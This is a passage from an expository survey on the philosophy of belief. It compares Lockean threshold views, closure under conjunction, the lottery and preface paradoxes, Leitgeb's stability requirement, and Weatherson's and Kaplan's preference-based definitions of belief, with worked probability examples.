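Closure also holds when only one of the premises is uncertain. If p entails q, anyone who believes p has at least as high a credence in q, and so believes it. If someone is certain of p and believes q, they also believe "p and q", because their credence in "p and q" is the same as their credence in q.

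### Belief as willingness to bet

Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, study the logic that results from defining belief as a credence above a fixed threshold. They interpret the threshold as the stake an agent would accept in a bet. At a threshold of 0.9, an agent believes p if she is willing to stake 90 cents on a bet that returns $1 if p is true, assuming that she values only money and the sums are small.

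This makes the failure of closure look reasonable. Suppose she has a credence of 0.94 in each of two independent propositions. She expects to gain 4 cents from a bet on either one. Her credence in the conjunction is about 0.884, so she expects to lose about 1.6 cents on a bet that both are true. It makes sense to take the first two bets and refuse the third, which costs the same but is less likely to win.

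With a threshold of 1/2, an agent can even believe two propositions and disbelieve their conjunction. In a race between three equally good horses, she believes of each horse that it will lose, since the probability of this is 2/3. The probability that horses 1 and 2 will both lose is only 1/3, so she believes that one of them will win. A threshold above 2/3 would not allow this combination of beliefs.

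Van Eijck and Renne's logic has one symbol for certainty, which they call knowledge, and another for belief. At every threshold, the agent believes whatever she is certain of and never believes a contradiction. If she believes p and is certain that p implies q, she believes q. But if she merely believes that p implies q, she may believe p without believing q, because the inference combines two uncertain premises. The agent is also certain of what she does and doesn't believe, though people often aren't.

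These rules don't fully describe belief above a threshold, as van Eijck and Renne show with an example adapted from Walley and Fine. Seven horses run a race, and we choose seven groups of three so that each horse belongs to exactly three groups. For each group, an agent believes that it contains the winner and does not believe that the winner is among the other four horses. With a suitable choice of groups, her beliefs obey all the rules above, and she never believes both a proposition and its negation.

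Still, no credences could produce these beliefs at any threshold. Each horse belongs to three of the seven groups of three and four of the seven groups of four, so her credences add up to 3 across the groups of three and 4 across the groups of four. On average, then, she is more confident in the groups of four, so she can't be above the threshold for all the groups of three and not above it for any of the groups of four.

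The rules leave out a principle about counting. Suppose she believes each of n propositions and is certain that at least as many propositions are true in a second set of n as in the first. Then she must believe at least one proposition in the second set. For a threshold of 1/2 there is a stronger version, in which she only needs to believe one proposition in the first set and not disbelieve the rest. Lenzen showed in 1980 that a logic with this version captures every principle that holds at that threshold. The stronger version fails at higher thresholds, for which Van Eijck and Renne could not find a complete logic.

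### Giving up closure

Kyburg, Foley and Christensen all respond to the paradoxes by rejecting closure. The preface paradox is the best argument for rejecting it, because the author seems entirely reasonable. She has good evidence for each claim and good evidence that she has made a mistake somewhere. Closure would require her to believe that her book, unlike most others of its kind, contains no mistakes.

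We can also compare the beliefs by the accuracy scoring that Easwaran and Dorst use. A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a scoring rule on which a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 19. Each of the author's claims then has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.19, or 0.8, while the belief that all 300 are true has an expected score of about −18. If she wants her beliefs to be accurate, she should keep the separate beliefs without combining them. She could make them consistent by giving up the belief that there is a mistake, as Pollock recommends. This would lower her expected score by only about 0.02 points with 300 claims, but by almost a full point with 1,000, because a mistake would then be nearly certain.

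Makinson concludes in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* that conjunction is unreliable in uncertain reasoning and that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. He still partly defends conjunction as a "lossy" rule. The bound 1 − n(1 − c) limits the loss of confidence. Each additional claim at a credence of 0.99 can lower our confidence in the conjunction by up to 0.01, so we can safely combine a few claims but not hundreds.

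This partially answers Stalnaker's objection that someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has no ground for rejecting its conclusion. If an argument has three or four well-supported premises, its conclusion will usually be well supported too, but if it has 300, at least one of them is probably false, which is a ground for doubting the conclusion. A contradiction among five beliefs is still a good reason to revise some of them, since at a threshold of 0.95 no coherent person has five jointly inconsistent beliefs.

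The answer is less convincing when there are only two premises. Someone who believes the shop is open and believes it has bread would be surprised to hear that they don't believe it is open and has bread. The preface shows that we may sometimes refuse to combine hundreds of beliefs, but the Lockean account lets us refuse to combine just two. It also requires people to track risk in a way they seldom do. We often draw a conclusion, forget how we reached it, and use it as a premise later, when our confidence in it may be higher than the original evidence supports. Weatherson has a different reply to the preface, based on the preference account.

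If inconsistent beliefs are sometimes rational, we need to know which ones. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, use versions of both paradoxes to work out how belief and credence constrain each other, and build a numerical model of a person's outright beliefs. We can use a person's beliefs to estimate her threshold. Suppose a woman believes of each ticket in a fair 21-ticket lottery that it will lose, but would not believe this if there were only 20 tickets. Her threshold is then at least 19/20 (0.95) and below 20/21 (about 0.952). If an author believes nine claims and also believes that at least one of them is false, the author's threshold must be below 0.9.

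This helps answer the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary, because we can infer the threshold from what a person believes instead of choosing it ourselves. One drawback is that we can no longer tell from logical form alone whether a set of beliefs is acceptable. A coherent person with a threshold of 0.95 cannot believe each of nine claims and also believe that at least one of them is false, but can do so with 300 claims.

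In *On the structure of rational acceptance*, Wheeler (2005) wants a solution to provide both a formal language that can express the acceptance of uncertain propositions and a logic that leads from rationally accepted premises only to rationally accepted conclusions. He argues that Hawthorne and Bovens provide the language but not the logic. With a fixed threshold below 1, such a logic cannot include the ordinary rule of conjunction, as the examples of the sunny day and the parcel show.

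### When threshold beliefs do combine

Closure can fail at any threshold below 1, but it doesn't fail for everyone. Suppose a woman's credences about which of four horses will win a race are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, and 0.05 each for C and D, and she believes any proposition in which her credence is at least 0.9. She believes that A or B will win, and everything else she believes follows from this, so her beliefs are closed. With a threshold of 0.65, her beliefs would not be closed. She would believe that A or C will win and that A or D will win, but not that A will win, even though both beliefs can be true only if A wins.

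Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out exactly when closure holds, assuming finitely many possibilities, each with a probability above 0. A closed set of beliefs contains a strongest belief, which entails all the others. They prove that the set is closed exactly when each possibility the strongest belief leaves open is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes combined. In the race, the strongest belief at a threshold of 0.9 excludes victories by C and D, which have a total probability of 0.1. The possibilities it leaves open have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, both greater than 0.1, so the set is closed.

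To prove this, suppose the woman's strongest belief left open that a particular horse will win, and that this horse was no more likely to win than all the horses ruled out by that belief combined. The proposition that this horse will lose would then be at least as probable as her strongest belief, so she would have to believe it too, even though it does not follow from her strongest belief.

Flaminio and colleagues also show how to tell whether any threshold will work. There must be a possibility more probable than all the less probable ones together, which they call a step. The race has a step at A, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4, and another at B, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1. So her beliefs are closed at thresholds above 0.5 and up to 0.6, and again above 0.7 and up to 0.9, but not between 0.6 and 0.7 or just above 0.9. A fair lottery has no steps, so the only thresholds that work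 are those so high that the person doesn't believe any particular ticket will lose.

It also follows that the more possibilities the person's strongest belief leaves open, the more confident they must be in it. If it leaves open n possibilities, its probability must be above n/(n + 1), which is about 0.952 for 20 possibilities and about 0.999 for 1,000. Closure is therefore easy to achieve when someone distinguishes only a few possibilities and one or two are much more likely than the others. It is much harder when there are many possibilities and none stands out.

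New information can make a person's beliefs closed. Suppose a woman thinks four horses are equally likely to win, and the threshold for belief is 0.75. She believes of each horse that it will lose, and these beliefs together are inconsistent with there being a winner. She then gets a tip that the winner will be horse 1 or horse 2. Flaminio and colleagues propose that she should change her credences as little as possible, raising her credence in the tip only to the threshold and keeping the proportions within each pair of horses the same. Her credences become 0.375 for each of the first two horses and 0.125 for each of the others. She now believes only that horse 1 or horse 2 will win and what follows from that, so her beliefs are closed.

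### Requiring stable confidence

Hannes Leitgeb restores closure with a theory on which, as Flaminio and colleagues explain, high credence is necessary for belief but not sufficient. The conjunction of everything a person believes must also be stable, meaning that their credence in it would stay above the threshold given any proposition that is consistent with it and has a probability above 0. The person believes everything this conjunction entails. Their beliefs are therefore closed, and they are all above the threshold because no proposition is less probable than one that entails it.

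The attraction of the idea is that we want to rely on our beliefs while we continue to learn. If something that we ourselves regard as possible could easily overturn a belief, it would be risky to build a long plan on it. For a threshold t, the condition is that every possibility the strongest belief leaves open has a probability greater than

t/(1 − t) × (the total probability of the possibilities it excludes).

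In the race with horses A, B, C and D, the belief that A or B will win has a credence of 0.9, but this falls to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, given that A does not win. The belief is therefore stable only for thresholds below 0.75. Stability is a stricter requirement than closure, since ordinary Lockean beliefs are closed here at a threshold of 0.9. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) connects the two accounts in another way. Asking whether one set of credences could explain how someone with stable beliefs revises them is equivalent to asking whether a series of Lockean belief sets, each with its own threshold, could all come from the same credences.

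Stability deals with Kyburg's lottery by not allowing the belief that a particular ticket will lose, because that belief would exclude a possibility just as probable as each of those that remain. In the preface case, it has the less welcome result that the author can't believe any particular claim she has made. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, and the threshold is 0.95. If we treat every combination of true and false claims as a separate possibility, the strongest stable proposition is that at least one of the claims is true.

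Leitgeb can avoid this because his theory makes beliefs relative to a partition, which is a way of dividing up the possibilities. If the author distinguishes only between the first claim being true and it being false, her credence of 0.99 in it is stable and she can believe it. The same holds for each of the other claims. But she cannot believe the first claim when she distinguishes all the combinations, although her evidence for it and her credence in it have not changed. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) argues that a stability requirement of this kind puts implausible limits on what people can believe at a given time, and denies that rational belief must be stable in anything like Leitgeb's sense. The author's case supports this criticism, since it is hard to see why thinking about the rest of the book should make her lose a belief she has good evidence for.

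## Belief as preferences that do not change when p is taken as given

Someone who believes that a shop is open sets off for it without planning what to do if it is shut. Functionalism about the mind defines mental states by what they do, and one thing a belief does is lead a person to treat a proposition as true when deciding what to do. Lottie's credence of 0.9999 that her ticket would lose didn't lead her to treat this as true, because she would not have given the ticket away for nothing. The preference account defines belief by comparing a person's ordinary ranking of their options with their ranking given p. If the two rankings are the same, the person believes p, because they already choose as they would if p were settled.

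### Preferring as if p

Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, used this comparison to state a condition on justified belief. They describe a man taking a train from Boston to Providence for a holiday, who asks a stranger whether it makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. The stranger says it does, because the ticket seller told him so. The man would mildly prefer an express, but it hardly matters to him. In a second case, a woman whose career depends on getting to Foxboro as soon as possible overhears the same conversation and thinks the ticket seller may have misunderstood the question. The two have the same evidence, but Fantl and McGrath judge that only the man is justified in believing that the train stops in Foxboro.

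They admit that this intuition will not persuade everyone, so they also give an argument. If a woman knows p, and knows that if p is true then A is the best thing she can do, it is rational for her to do A. They strengthen this principle in stages:

1. She need not know that A will turn out better. In the card game Hearts, a player may have good reason to play the ace rather than the two if someone leads a diamond, without knowing that the ace will turn out better. Once she knows that someone has led a diamond, it is rational for her to prefer the ace outright.
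2. She need not know p either. What it is rational to prefer depends on a person's evidence and fundamental preferences. If one woman knows p and another with the same evidence and fundamental preferences is only justified in believing it, the same preferences are rational for both.
3. The principle also works in reverse. Suppose she is justified in believing p and it is rational for her to prefer A to B. If it were not rational for her to prefer A given p, it would be rational to be indifferent or to prefer B given p. By the earlier steps the same would then be true without the supposition, which contradicts what we assumed.

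This leads to their norm that a person is justified in believing p only if it is rational for them to "prefer as if p", meaning that for any states of affairs A and B, it is rational for them to prefer A to B given p just when it is rational for them to prefer A to B in fact. The man on holiday meets this condition because he prefers boarding the train to making further enquiries, and would still prefer it given that the train stops in Foxboro. The woman does not meet it because it is rational for her to check first, but given that the train stops in Foxboro, checking would only waste time.

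The condition allows a justified believer to have reason to enquire further. If someone offers a large reward for checking what day of the week it is, checking is rational both when we take it as given that today is Tuesday and when we do not. The preference for checking is the same in both cases, so the reward does not prevent anyone from being justified in believing that it is Tuesday.

Fantl and McGrath mention a related view, which Mark Kaplan calls the Contextualized Act View, that a person believes p in a context exactly when they are disposed in that context to act as if p is true. Weatherson starts from a similarly simple idea, that to believe p is to prefer as if p. If so, a person is justified in believing p only if they are justified in preferring as if p. We would then expect something like Fantl and McGrath's condition to hold even if practical interests had no bearing on justification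 itself.

### The definition

Weatherson's 2005 definition, in symbols, is

Bel(p) ↔ ∀A ∀B ∀q ((A ≥ B | q) ↔ (A ≥ B | p ∧ q)).

Here Bel(p) means that the agent believes p, and "A ≥ B | q" means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B given q. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ↔ means "if and only if", and ∧ means "and". In words, an agent believes p if and only if, for all the options A and B and all the propositions q that matter, taking p as given in addition to q does not change how the agent ranks A and B.

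It seems trivial to Weatherson that if someone believes p, adding p to whatever they are already supposing should not change their preferences. The bold claim is that having such stable preferences is enough for belief, even without a feeling of conviction or a readiness to assert p.

The definition requires the order of the agent's preferences to stay the same when p is taken as given, but their strength can change. In the earlier bet with $5 at risk, accepting is worth 40 cents on average to a person with credence 0.9, and a dollar given that the historical claim is true. The person prefers accepting to declining in both cases, so this choice is compatible with belief. But someone who is exactly indifferent between accepting and declining a bet on p would prefer to accept it given p, and so does not believe p.

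The definition also leaves open what a preference is. Weatherson reduces belief to other mental states, as the Lockean account does, and does not try to define it in terms of behaviour or anything else outside the mind.

### Which options count

If A and B can be any options at all, the definition implies that almost nobody believes anything that could have been false. Weatherson imagines waving at a statue and being offered a bet on whether random quantum effects will make it wave back. If it does, he lives forever in paradise, and if it does not, he loses a penny. He would take this bet, since even a minute chance of paradise is worth a penny. But given that the statue will not wave, he would rather keep the penny. He obviously believes that the statue will not wave, but the unrestricted definition implies that he does not.

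A finite prize can also make such a bet worth taking. Declining the bet amounts to betting that the statue will stay still, gaining one penny if it does and losing the prize if it doesn't. By the formula l/(g + l), if someone has a credence of 0.999999 that the statue will stay still, and we treat money as utility, a prize of $10,000 is enough to make the bet worth taking. For any credence below 1, some prize is large enough. Without a restriction on the options, the preference account would therefore require certainty for belief, as a Lockean account with a threshold of 1 does.

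Weatherson's solution is to count only options that are both live and salient for the agent. An option is live if the agent can take it, and salient if the agent takes it seriously in deliberation. Betting thousands of dollars on gambling sites from his phone is a live option for Weatherson, but it is not salient, because he knows that it is a bad idea and does not reconsider it every time he makes a decision. Playing centre field for the Boston Red Sox may be salient if he is prone to daydreams, but it is not live. Nobody has offered him the bet on the statue, and supposing that the statue will not wave does not change his preferences among the options he does have, so he believes that it will not wave.

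The agent, not the person describing the agent's beliefs, must be able to take the options and must take them seriously. Otherwise, the truth of a sentence about someone's beliefs could depend on who said it, and Weatherson sees little evidence for that. An option also does not count merely because the agent ought to consider it. A reckless driver may ignore a sensible option, such as stopping to check the brakes, and so believe that the brakes work, though whether the driver should believe this is a separate question.

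Fantl and McGrath's condition covers "any states of affairs", so it also needs a restriction. They apply their argument only where its premises would remain true if the person actually faced the choice between A and B. If being offered an enormous bet would take away someone's justification for believing p, the fact that they would refuse it does not show that they lack justification now.

### Which suppositions count

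The definition compares preferences given q because a risk may not show up in ordinary preferences. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to drive to a shop and has credence 0.95 that it is open. She values a successful trip at 1, a wasted trip at −1, and staying at home at 0. But a friend may arrive on an early train, in which case a wasted trip would make her miss the friend and would have a value of −39. She thinks the early train has a 1% chance, independent of whether the shop is open.

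The trip has an expected value of about 0.88, so she prefers to go, and she still prefers to go given that the shop is open. But given that the friend is on the early train, the expected value is 0.95 − (0.05 × 39), or −1, and she prefers to stay at home. Given also that the shop is open, she prefers to go. Supposing that the shop is open therefore changes one of her conditional preferences. If the early train is among the possibilities that matter, she does not believe that the shop is open.

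To say which possibilities matter, Weatherson introduces three terms:

- A proposition is relevant if the agent tends to treat its truth as a serious question, and supposing it true or supposing it false changes some of the agent's preferences between live, salient options.
- A proposition is salient if the agent is currently considering whether it is true.
- A proposition is active relative to p if it is a relevant or salient proposition, or a conjunction of such propositions, and is consistent with p. Weatherson requires consistency because it may be hard to make sense of preferences given a contradiction.

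In the definition, q covers only active propositions. If the woman is disposed to take the possibility of the early train seriously, it is relevant, because supposing it true makes her prefer to stay at home. If she is not disposed to take it seriously and is not thinking about it, it does not count, and this choice does not stop her from believing that the shop is open. The seriousness requirement is meant to exclude wild hypotheses. Weatherson would stop writing his paper if he supposed that aliens were about to kill everyone writing about epistemology, but he does not take this possibility seriously, so it does not affect his beliefs.

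These restrictions make belief depend on what a person pays attention to as well as on confidence and interests. Two people with the same credences and options can differ in what they believe because only one of them seriously considers the early train. This fits the idea that believing something involves not worrying about the ways it might be false. It also means a person can gain a belief by being less thoughtful.

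### Caesar's breakfast

Even with these restrictions, the definition goes wrong about propositions that make no practical difference. Weatherson believes that Julius Caesar had some breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon, but this belief makes almost no difference to his choices. If he takes it as given that Caesar had breakfast, his preferences stay the same, so by the definition he believes it. But his preferences also stay the same if he takes it as given that Caesar had no breakfast, so by the definition he believes that too. The definition therefore gives him contradictory beliefs, even though his actual opinion is consistent.

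Weatherson's repair is to treat believing and not believing as if they were further options, between which the agent also has preferences. It works as follows:

1. A proposition p is eligible for belief if it meets the original condition: supposing p changes none of the agent's preferences between live, salient options, given any active proposition.
2. When we ask whether the agent believes p, we also count believing p and not believing p as options. We do the same with believing and not believing each proposition q that is relevant or salient.
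3. For any proposition, the agent prefers believing it to not believing it just when it is eligible and the agent's credence in it is greater than 1/2.
4. The same rule holds on any supposition, with the agent's credence given that supposition in place of the ordinary credence.
5. The agent believes p just when supposing p changes none of the agent's preferences between any of these options, old or new, given any active proposition.

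Suppose Weatherson's credence that Caesar had breakfast is 0.9. Both this proposition and its negation are eligible, because neither makes a practical difference. His credence that Caesar had no breakfast is 0.1, so he does not prefer believing this to not believing it. But given that Caesar had no breakfast, his credence in it is 1, and he does prefer believing it. Since the supposition changes a preference, he does not believe that Caesar had no breakfast. He prefers believing that Caesar had breakfast whether or not he supposes it, so he believes it if no other question is relevant or salient.

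We can use the rule to work out an agent's preferences about believing without first knowing what the agent believes, because the agent's credences and ordinary preferences settle whether a proposition is eligible. Defining belief in terms of preferences about believing is therefore not circular, and it still reduces belief to credence and preference. However, we stipulate the preferences about believing rather than infer them from choices we could observe the agent making.

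### Objections to the repair

People can have reasons not to believe something that have nothing to do with whether it is true. Weatherson considers someone who is highly confident of being brilliant but would rather not believe it, because the belief would be immodest. He replies that being highly confident is just as immodest, so any such reason should already affect the person's credence.

This reply is less helpful when the reason is a threat. In one of Fantl and McGrath's examples, someone will suffer great pain unless they stop believing that George W. Bush is president. They should try to give up the belief, but they are still justified in holding it. Unlike modesty, the threat can't naturally be reflected in a credence, because it is not evidence about who is president. Weatherson's rule gives the right result here only because it ignores the pain. Fantl and McGrath cite Robert Nozick,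 who distinguished whether p is rational to believe from whether it would be rational to get oneself to believe it. The preference in Weatherson's rule must reflect whether p is rational to believe, not whether having the belief would be useful. This preference resembles the preference for accuracy from which Easwaran and Dorst derive a threshold. They would set the threshold at 1/2 for a person for whom a false belief is exactly as bad as a true one is good.

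Another objection is that believing is not an action. Weatherson agrees, and says this is why he offers the rule as a supplement to the original theory and not as a consequence of it. A related objection is that nobody can choose what to believe. Weatherson is not fully convinced of this, but says his account works even if it is true. Functionalists already hold that some principles of rationality are part of what it is to have a mind, and they use these principles to work out what mental states people have. People often cannot help being in those states. So Weatherson thinks we can attribute a preference for believing p to anyone who is more confident of p than not, even if they never face a choice about it.

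The most serious objection is that the repair indirectly imposes a threshold. If the aim is to prevent belief at a credence of 1/2 or less, we could add that requirement to the definition and leave out preferences about believing. The first of Weatherson's three replies is that a systematic theory is nicer than one with an ad hoc clause. This is not very persuasive, since the rule about preferring to believe is also a stipulation, and much more complicated than the clause it replaces.

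His other replies are better. One is that the repair does more than exclude credences of 1/2 or less. Supposing p can also change which other propositions the agent prefers to believe, and this can prevent belief even at a credence of 0.7. The last is that the repair lets him prove a limited form of conjunction closure. With only the simple clause, every proposition that made no practical difference would be subject to an ordinary threshold of 1/2. Conjunction closure would then fail for beliefs about history, as it does for Lockean beliefs.

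### Preferring to assert p

Mark Kaplan gave a different preference-based definition of belief in *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996). On his definition, you believe p if and only if you would prefer to assert p in a situation where your only aim was to assert the truth about whether p, and your only options were to assert p, to assert not-p, or to assert neither.

Kaplan replaces the agent's actual aims with a single imagined aim. This solves the problem of Caesar's breakfast, since a person whose only aim was to assert the truth about it would have a preference about what to say. It also makes the stakes irrelevant. If the two people on the platform in Boston cared only about asserting the truth about the train, the woman's career would not matter, and we would have no reason to expect them to differ.

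The imagined aim causes another problem when p is about what the person wants. In Weatherson's example, he is thirsty and thinks he would like a beer. If his only aim were to assert the truth about whether he would like one, he would not want a beer, and so he would prefer to assert that he would not like one. By Kaplan's definition, he therefore does not believe that he would like a beer. This happens because the imagined situation used to test for the belief would change the facts the belief is about. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, after work by Robert Shope. Kaplan answered one version of the problem, in which the definition seems to imply that everybody believes their only desire is to assert the truth. Weatherson argues from the beer example that Kaplan cannot answer every version.

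Kaplan's definition also allows a coherent person to believe something they regard as highly improbable. This can happen when a detailed claim is worth more if true than its denial would be. Suppose a historian has credence 0.4 in a detailed account of how a battle began. For her, asserting the account is worth 3 if it is true, asserting its denial is worth only 0.5 if that is true, any false assertion is worth −1, and silence is worth 0. Asserting the account has an expected value of (0.4 × 3) − 0.6, or 0.6, while asserting the denial has an expected value of (0.6 × 0.5) − 0.4, or −0.1. She would prefer to assert the account, so by Kaplan's definition she believes it, although she thinks it is probably false.

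Weatherson regards this result as close to a refutation. Kaplan accepted it, and held that it looks absurd only to someone who already thinks of belief as confidence above a threshold. Weatherson replies that he rejects the threshold and still finds the result absurd. Kaplan also argued that any theory must revise our ordinary notion of belief, because we expect beliefs to be consistent but allow them to fall short of certainty, and we cannot have both. Weatherson answers that we can have both if we require consistency only among salient propositions. The football pundit who gives her favourite a 30 per cent chance shows that the result is not absurd for every use of "think" or "believe". But Kaplan's definition seems to describe what a person would offer as their best answer, which may be quite different from what they would rely on in making plans.

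### Ignoring what happens if p is false

Economists have also defined belief by preference, mainly to study what the players in a game believe about one another. Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to derive a person's probabilities from their preferences, if those preferences are consistent in certain ways. Morris (1996), in *The logic of belief and belief change*, extended Savage's approach to the logical properties of belief, such as whether a person who believes p and believes q also believes "p and q".

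Asheim (2000) briefly states Morris's main definition in *Deriving Belief Operators from Preferences*. The world has finitely many possible states, and an act is any assignment of a utility to each of them. A state is "Savage-null" for a person if they are indifferent between any two acts that differ only in that state. The person has a "Savage-belief" in p just when every state in which p is false is Savage-null. A person with this belief is therefore indifferent between any two acts that have the same results wherever p is true, however much their results differ where p is false.

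Anyone who Savage-believes p and Savage-believes q also Savage-believes "p and q", because they ignore every state in which either is false. But the standard for Savage-belief is extremely high. Weatherson would not be indifferent between nothing and a free ticket to paradise that is valid only if the statue waves, so he does not have a Savage-belief that it will stay still. For anyone who maximises expected utility, a state is Savage-null only if it has credence 0, because every way of assigning utilities to states counts as an act, whether or not anyone could perform it. For such a person, a Savage-belief is therefore a belief held with credence 1. Savage-belief is in effect Weatherson's definition without the restriction to live and salient options.

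Some of the economists' other definitions are slightly less demanding. A person has what Morris calls a strong belief that p if they prefer one act to another whenever the first is better in every state in which p is true, whatever happens in the other states. A woman might strongly believe that the statue will stay still because she treats its waving as infinitely less likely than its staying still, so that the possibility of a wave matters to her only as a tie-breaker. She would accept the free ticket to paradise but would not pay a penny for it. Because she would accept the ticket, she does not have a Savage-belief that the statue will stay still.

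If a person can compare any two acts, strong belief is the same as belief with probability 1, setting aside possibilities that only break ties. If they cannot compare some acts, they may strongly believe two propositions without strongly believing their conjunction. Asheim gives an example with three states and utilities of at most 1. A woman strongly believes that the true state is 1 or 2, and also that it is 1 or 3. If she strongly believed that the state is 1, she would have to prefer act x to act y in this table.

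| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |

If z were possible, she would prefer z to y, because z is better in states 1 and 2, and she would prefer x to z, because x is better in states 1 and 3. She would therefore have to prefer x to y. But z's utility of 2 in state 2 is above the limit, and without acts like z she need not prefer x to y. Asheim points out that utilities always have limits when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as in most games. He therefore proposes another definition, on which a person believes p if there is some set of states, all with p true, such that they prefer one act to another whenever it is at least as good in every state in the set and better in at least one. Beliefs of this kind combine whether or not utilities have limits.

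*The semantics of preference-based belief operators* (Asheim and Søvik 2003) defines a further kind of belief that is hard to overturn. A person "fully believes" p if they would still believe p on any supposition that leaves p possible for them. Suppose a woman thinks Ann is infinitely more likely to chair a meeting than Ben or Carol, and thinks neither Ben nor Carol is infinitely more likely than the other. She fully believes that Ann will chair it, because any supposition that leaves this possible also leaves it the most likely outcome. But she does not fully believe that Ann or Ben will chair it. If she supposes that Ann will not, Ben still could, but she no longer believes that Ann or Ben will. A person who fully believes two propositions also fully believes their conjunction, but can fully believe a proposition without fully believing something that obviously follows from it.

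None of these definitions counts a credence of 0.9 that it will be sunny tomorrow as a belief. This may not matter in game theory, where a player may be certain that a rational opponent will not make a foolish move. But most everyday beliefs, like the one about the weather, leave some chance of error that would matter if someone offered the right bet. Weatherson can count them as beliefs because he requires only that the possibility of error not change how people rank the options they are actually considering.

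## Conjunction under the preference account

Savage-beliefs combine under conjunction only because they are certainties. Weatherson wants beliefs that fall short of certainty to combine as well, and his 2005 definition partly achieves this. He proves that an agent with coherent credences who believes p and believes q also believes their conjunction, provided that p, q and the conjunction are all salient.

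### The proof

On Weatherson's definition, someone believes p when supposing p changes none of the preferences that count, including those between believing and not believing. The idea behind the proof is that if supposing q makes no difference, and supposing p in addition to q makes no further difference, then supposing both makes no difference.

Weatherson starts by showing that the agent prefers believing "p and q" to not believing it, as long as the conjunction is eligible for belief:

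1. The agent believes q, and so prefers believing q to not believing it.
2. The agent also believes p, so supposing p does not change this preference. It is among the preferences that count because q is salient.
3. The agent therefore prefers believing q given p. By the rule for preferences about believing, Pr(q | p) is above 1/2.
4. Given p, the conjunction is true exactly when q is. So Pr(p and q | p) is also above 1/2, and given p the agent prefers believing the conjunction.
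5. Supposing p does not change the agent's preferences about believing the conjunction either, because the conjunction is salient. So the agent prefers believing it even without supposing p.

He must then show that the conjunction is eligible, meaning that supposing it changes none of the agent's preferences between live, salient options, given any active proposition. Let A and B be two such options, and let s be an active proposition consistent with "p and q".

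1. Because the agent believes q, they rank A and B the same way given s as they do given "q and s".
2. Since q is salient and s is active, "q and s" is active too. Because the agent believes p, they rank A and B the same way given "q and s" as they do given "p and q and s".
3. So they rank A and B the same way given s as they do given "p and q and s".

If q were not salient, "q and s" might not be among the suppositions that count, and we could infer nothing from the agent's belief in p about their preferences given "q and s". The same reasoning applies to preferences about believing, because when all three propositions are salient, the same options of believing and not believing count for each. Supposing the conjunction therefore changes no preference that matters, so the agent believes it.

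Two beliefs about salient propositions must also be consistent. If p and q could not both be true, Pr(q | p) would be 0, but it has to be above 1/2 for anyone who believes both.

### Two claims at 0.7

The theorem implies that anyone who believes p and believes q also believes their conjunction. Someone who is confident of p and confident of q need not believe the conjunction, because they may believe neither p nor q.

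In Weatherson's example, an agent has a credence of 0.7 in each of two independent claims, p and q, neither of which bears on the agent's decision. The claims and their conjunction are all salient. The credence in the conjunction is 0.49, so the agent does not prefer to believe it. Given p, however, the credence in the conjunction is 0.7, so the agent does prefer to believe it. Because supposing p changes this preference, the agent does not believe p. By the same reasoning, the agent does not believe q.

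The same thing happens to any two independent claims that make no practical difference if the credence in each is above 1/2 but no higher than the square root of 1/2 (about 0.707). If the credence in each is 0.75, the conjunction has a credence of about 0.56, so this calculation no longer excludes either belief. A Lockean with a threshold of 0.65 would say that the agent in Weatherson's example believes each claim but not the conjunction. Weatherson avoids this mismatch by denying that the agent believes either claim.

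The preference account has a strange consequence for a man whose credence is 0.7 that Caesar had breakfast before crossing the Rubicon. At first he believes it. He then wonders whether Pompey had supper that evening, for which his credence is also 0.7, and whether both happened. He now believes neither claim, although he has learned nothing about Caesar and thinks the two meals are unrelated.

Practical choices can have the same effect. Weatherson describes a game in which Morten chooses one of two sentences, says whether it is true, and wins $50 if he is right. The red sentence is that two plus two equals four. The blue sentence joins two historical claims, and Morten has excellent but imperfect evidence for each. The red sentence is the better choice, even if he supposes that one of the historical claims is true, because the other might be false. But if he supposes that both are true, the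 blue sentence is just as safe. Given either claim, then, supposing the other changes how he ranks his options, so by the 2005 definition he believes neither.

Weatherson now calls this result "overkill". He thinks that if Morten relies on both claims and picks the blue sentence, Morten lacks only one piece of knowledge. He compares this to a professor who ought to accept at least one of two requests for work but turns down both. The professor did one wrong thing, though there may be no fact about which refusal was wrong. Similarly, Weatherson thinks it is usually indeterminate which of the two claims someone in Morten's position knows.

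Weatherson also has a new argument for closure. Taking two premises for granted means ruling out every possibility in which either is false, which is the same as taking their conjunction for granted. In *Belief*, a chapter of *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) drops the rule that a credence above 1/2 is enough for belief in a proposition that makes no practical difference. He also stops comparing preferences given other active propositions. The 2005 proof relies on both the rule and the comparison, so it does not carry over to the new theory.

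### A hundred claims at 0.99

We can calculate from the 2005 definition that people would lose not just beliefs held with a credence of 0.7, which may not seem a great loss, but also beliefs they hold with much more confidence.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims, none of which affects her choices. She is considering each claim and whether all of them are true. Her credence that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, so she does not prefer to believe that they are. If she supposes that one claim is true, that credence rises only to about 0.370, which does not change her preference.

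However, the definition also compares her preferences given active propositions, and any conjunction of the claims is active.

1. Given 31 of the claims, 69 are still uncertain. Her credence in the whole conjunction is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.4998, and she does not prefer to believe it.
2. Given those 31 and one more, 68 are still uncertain. Her credence in the whole conjunction is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 0.505, and she does prefer to believe it.

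One of her preferences therefore changes when she supposes that the extra claim is true, so she does not believe that claim. Any of the 100 claims could have been the extra one, so she believes none of them.

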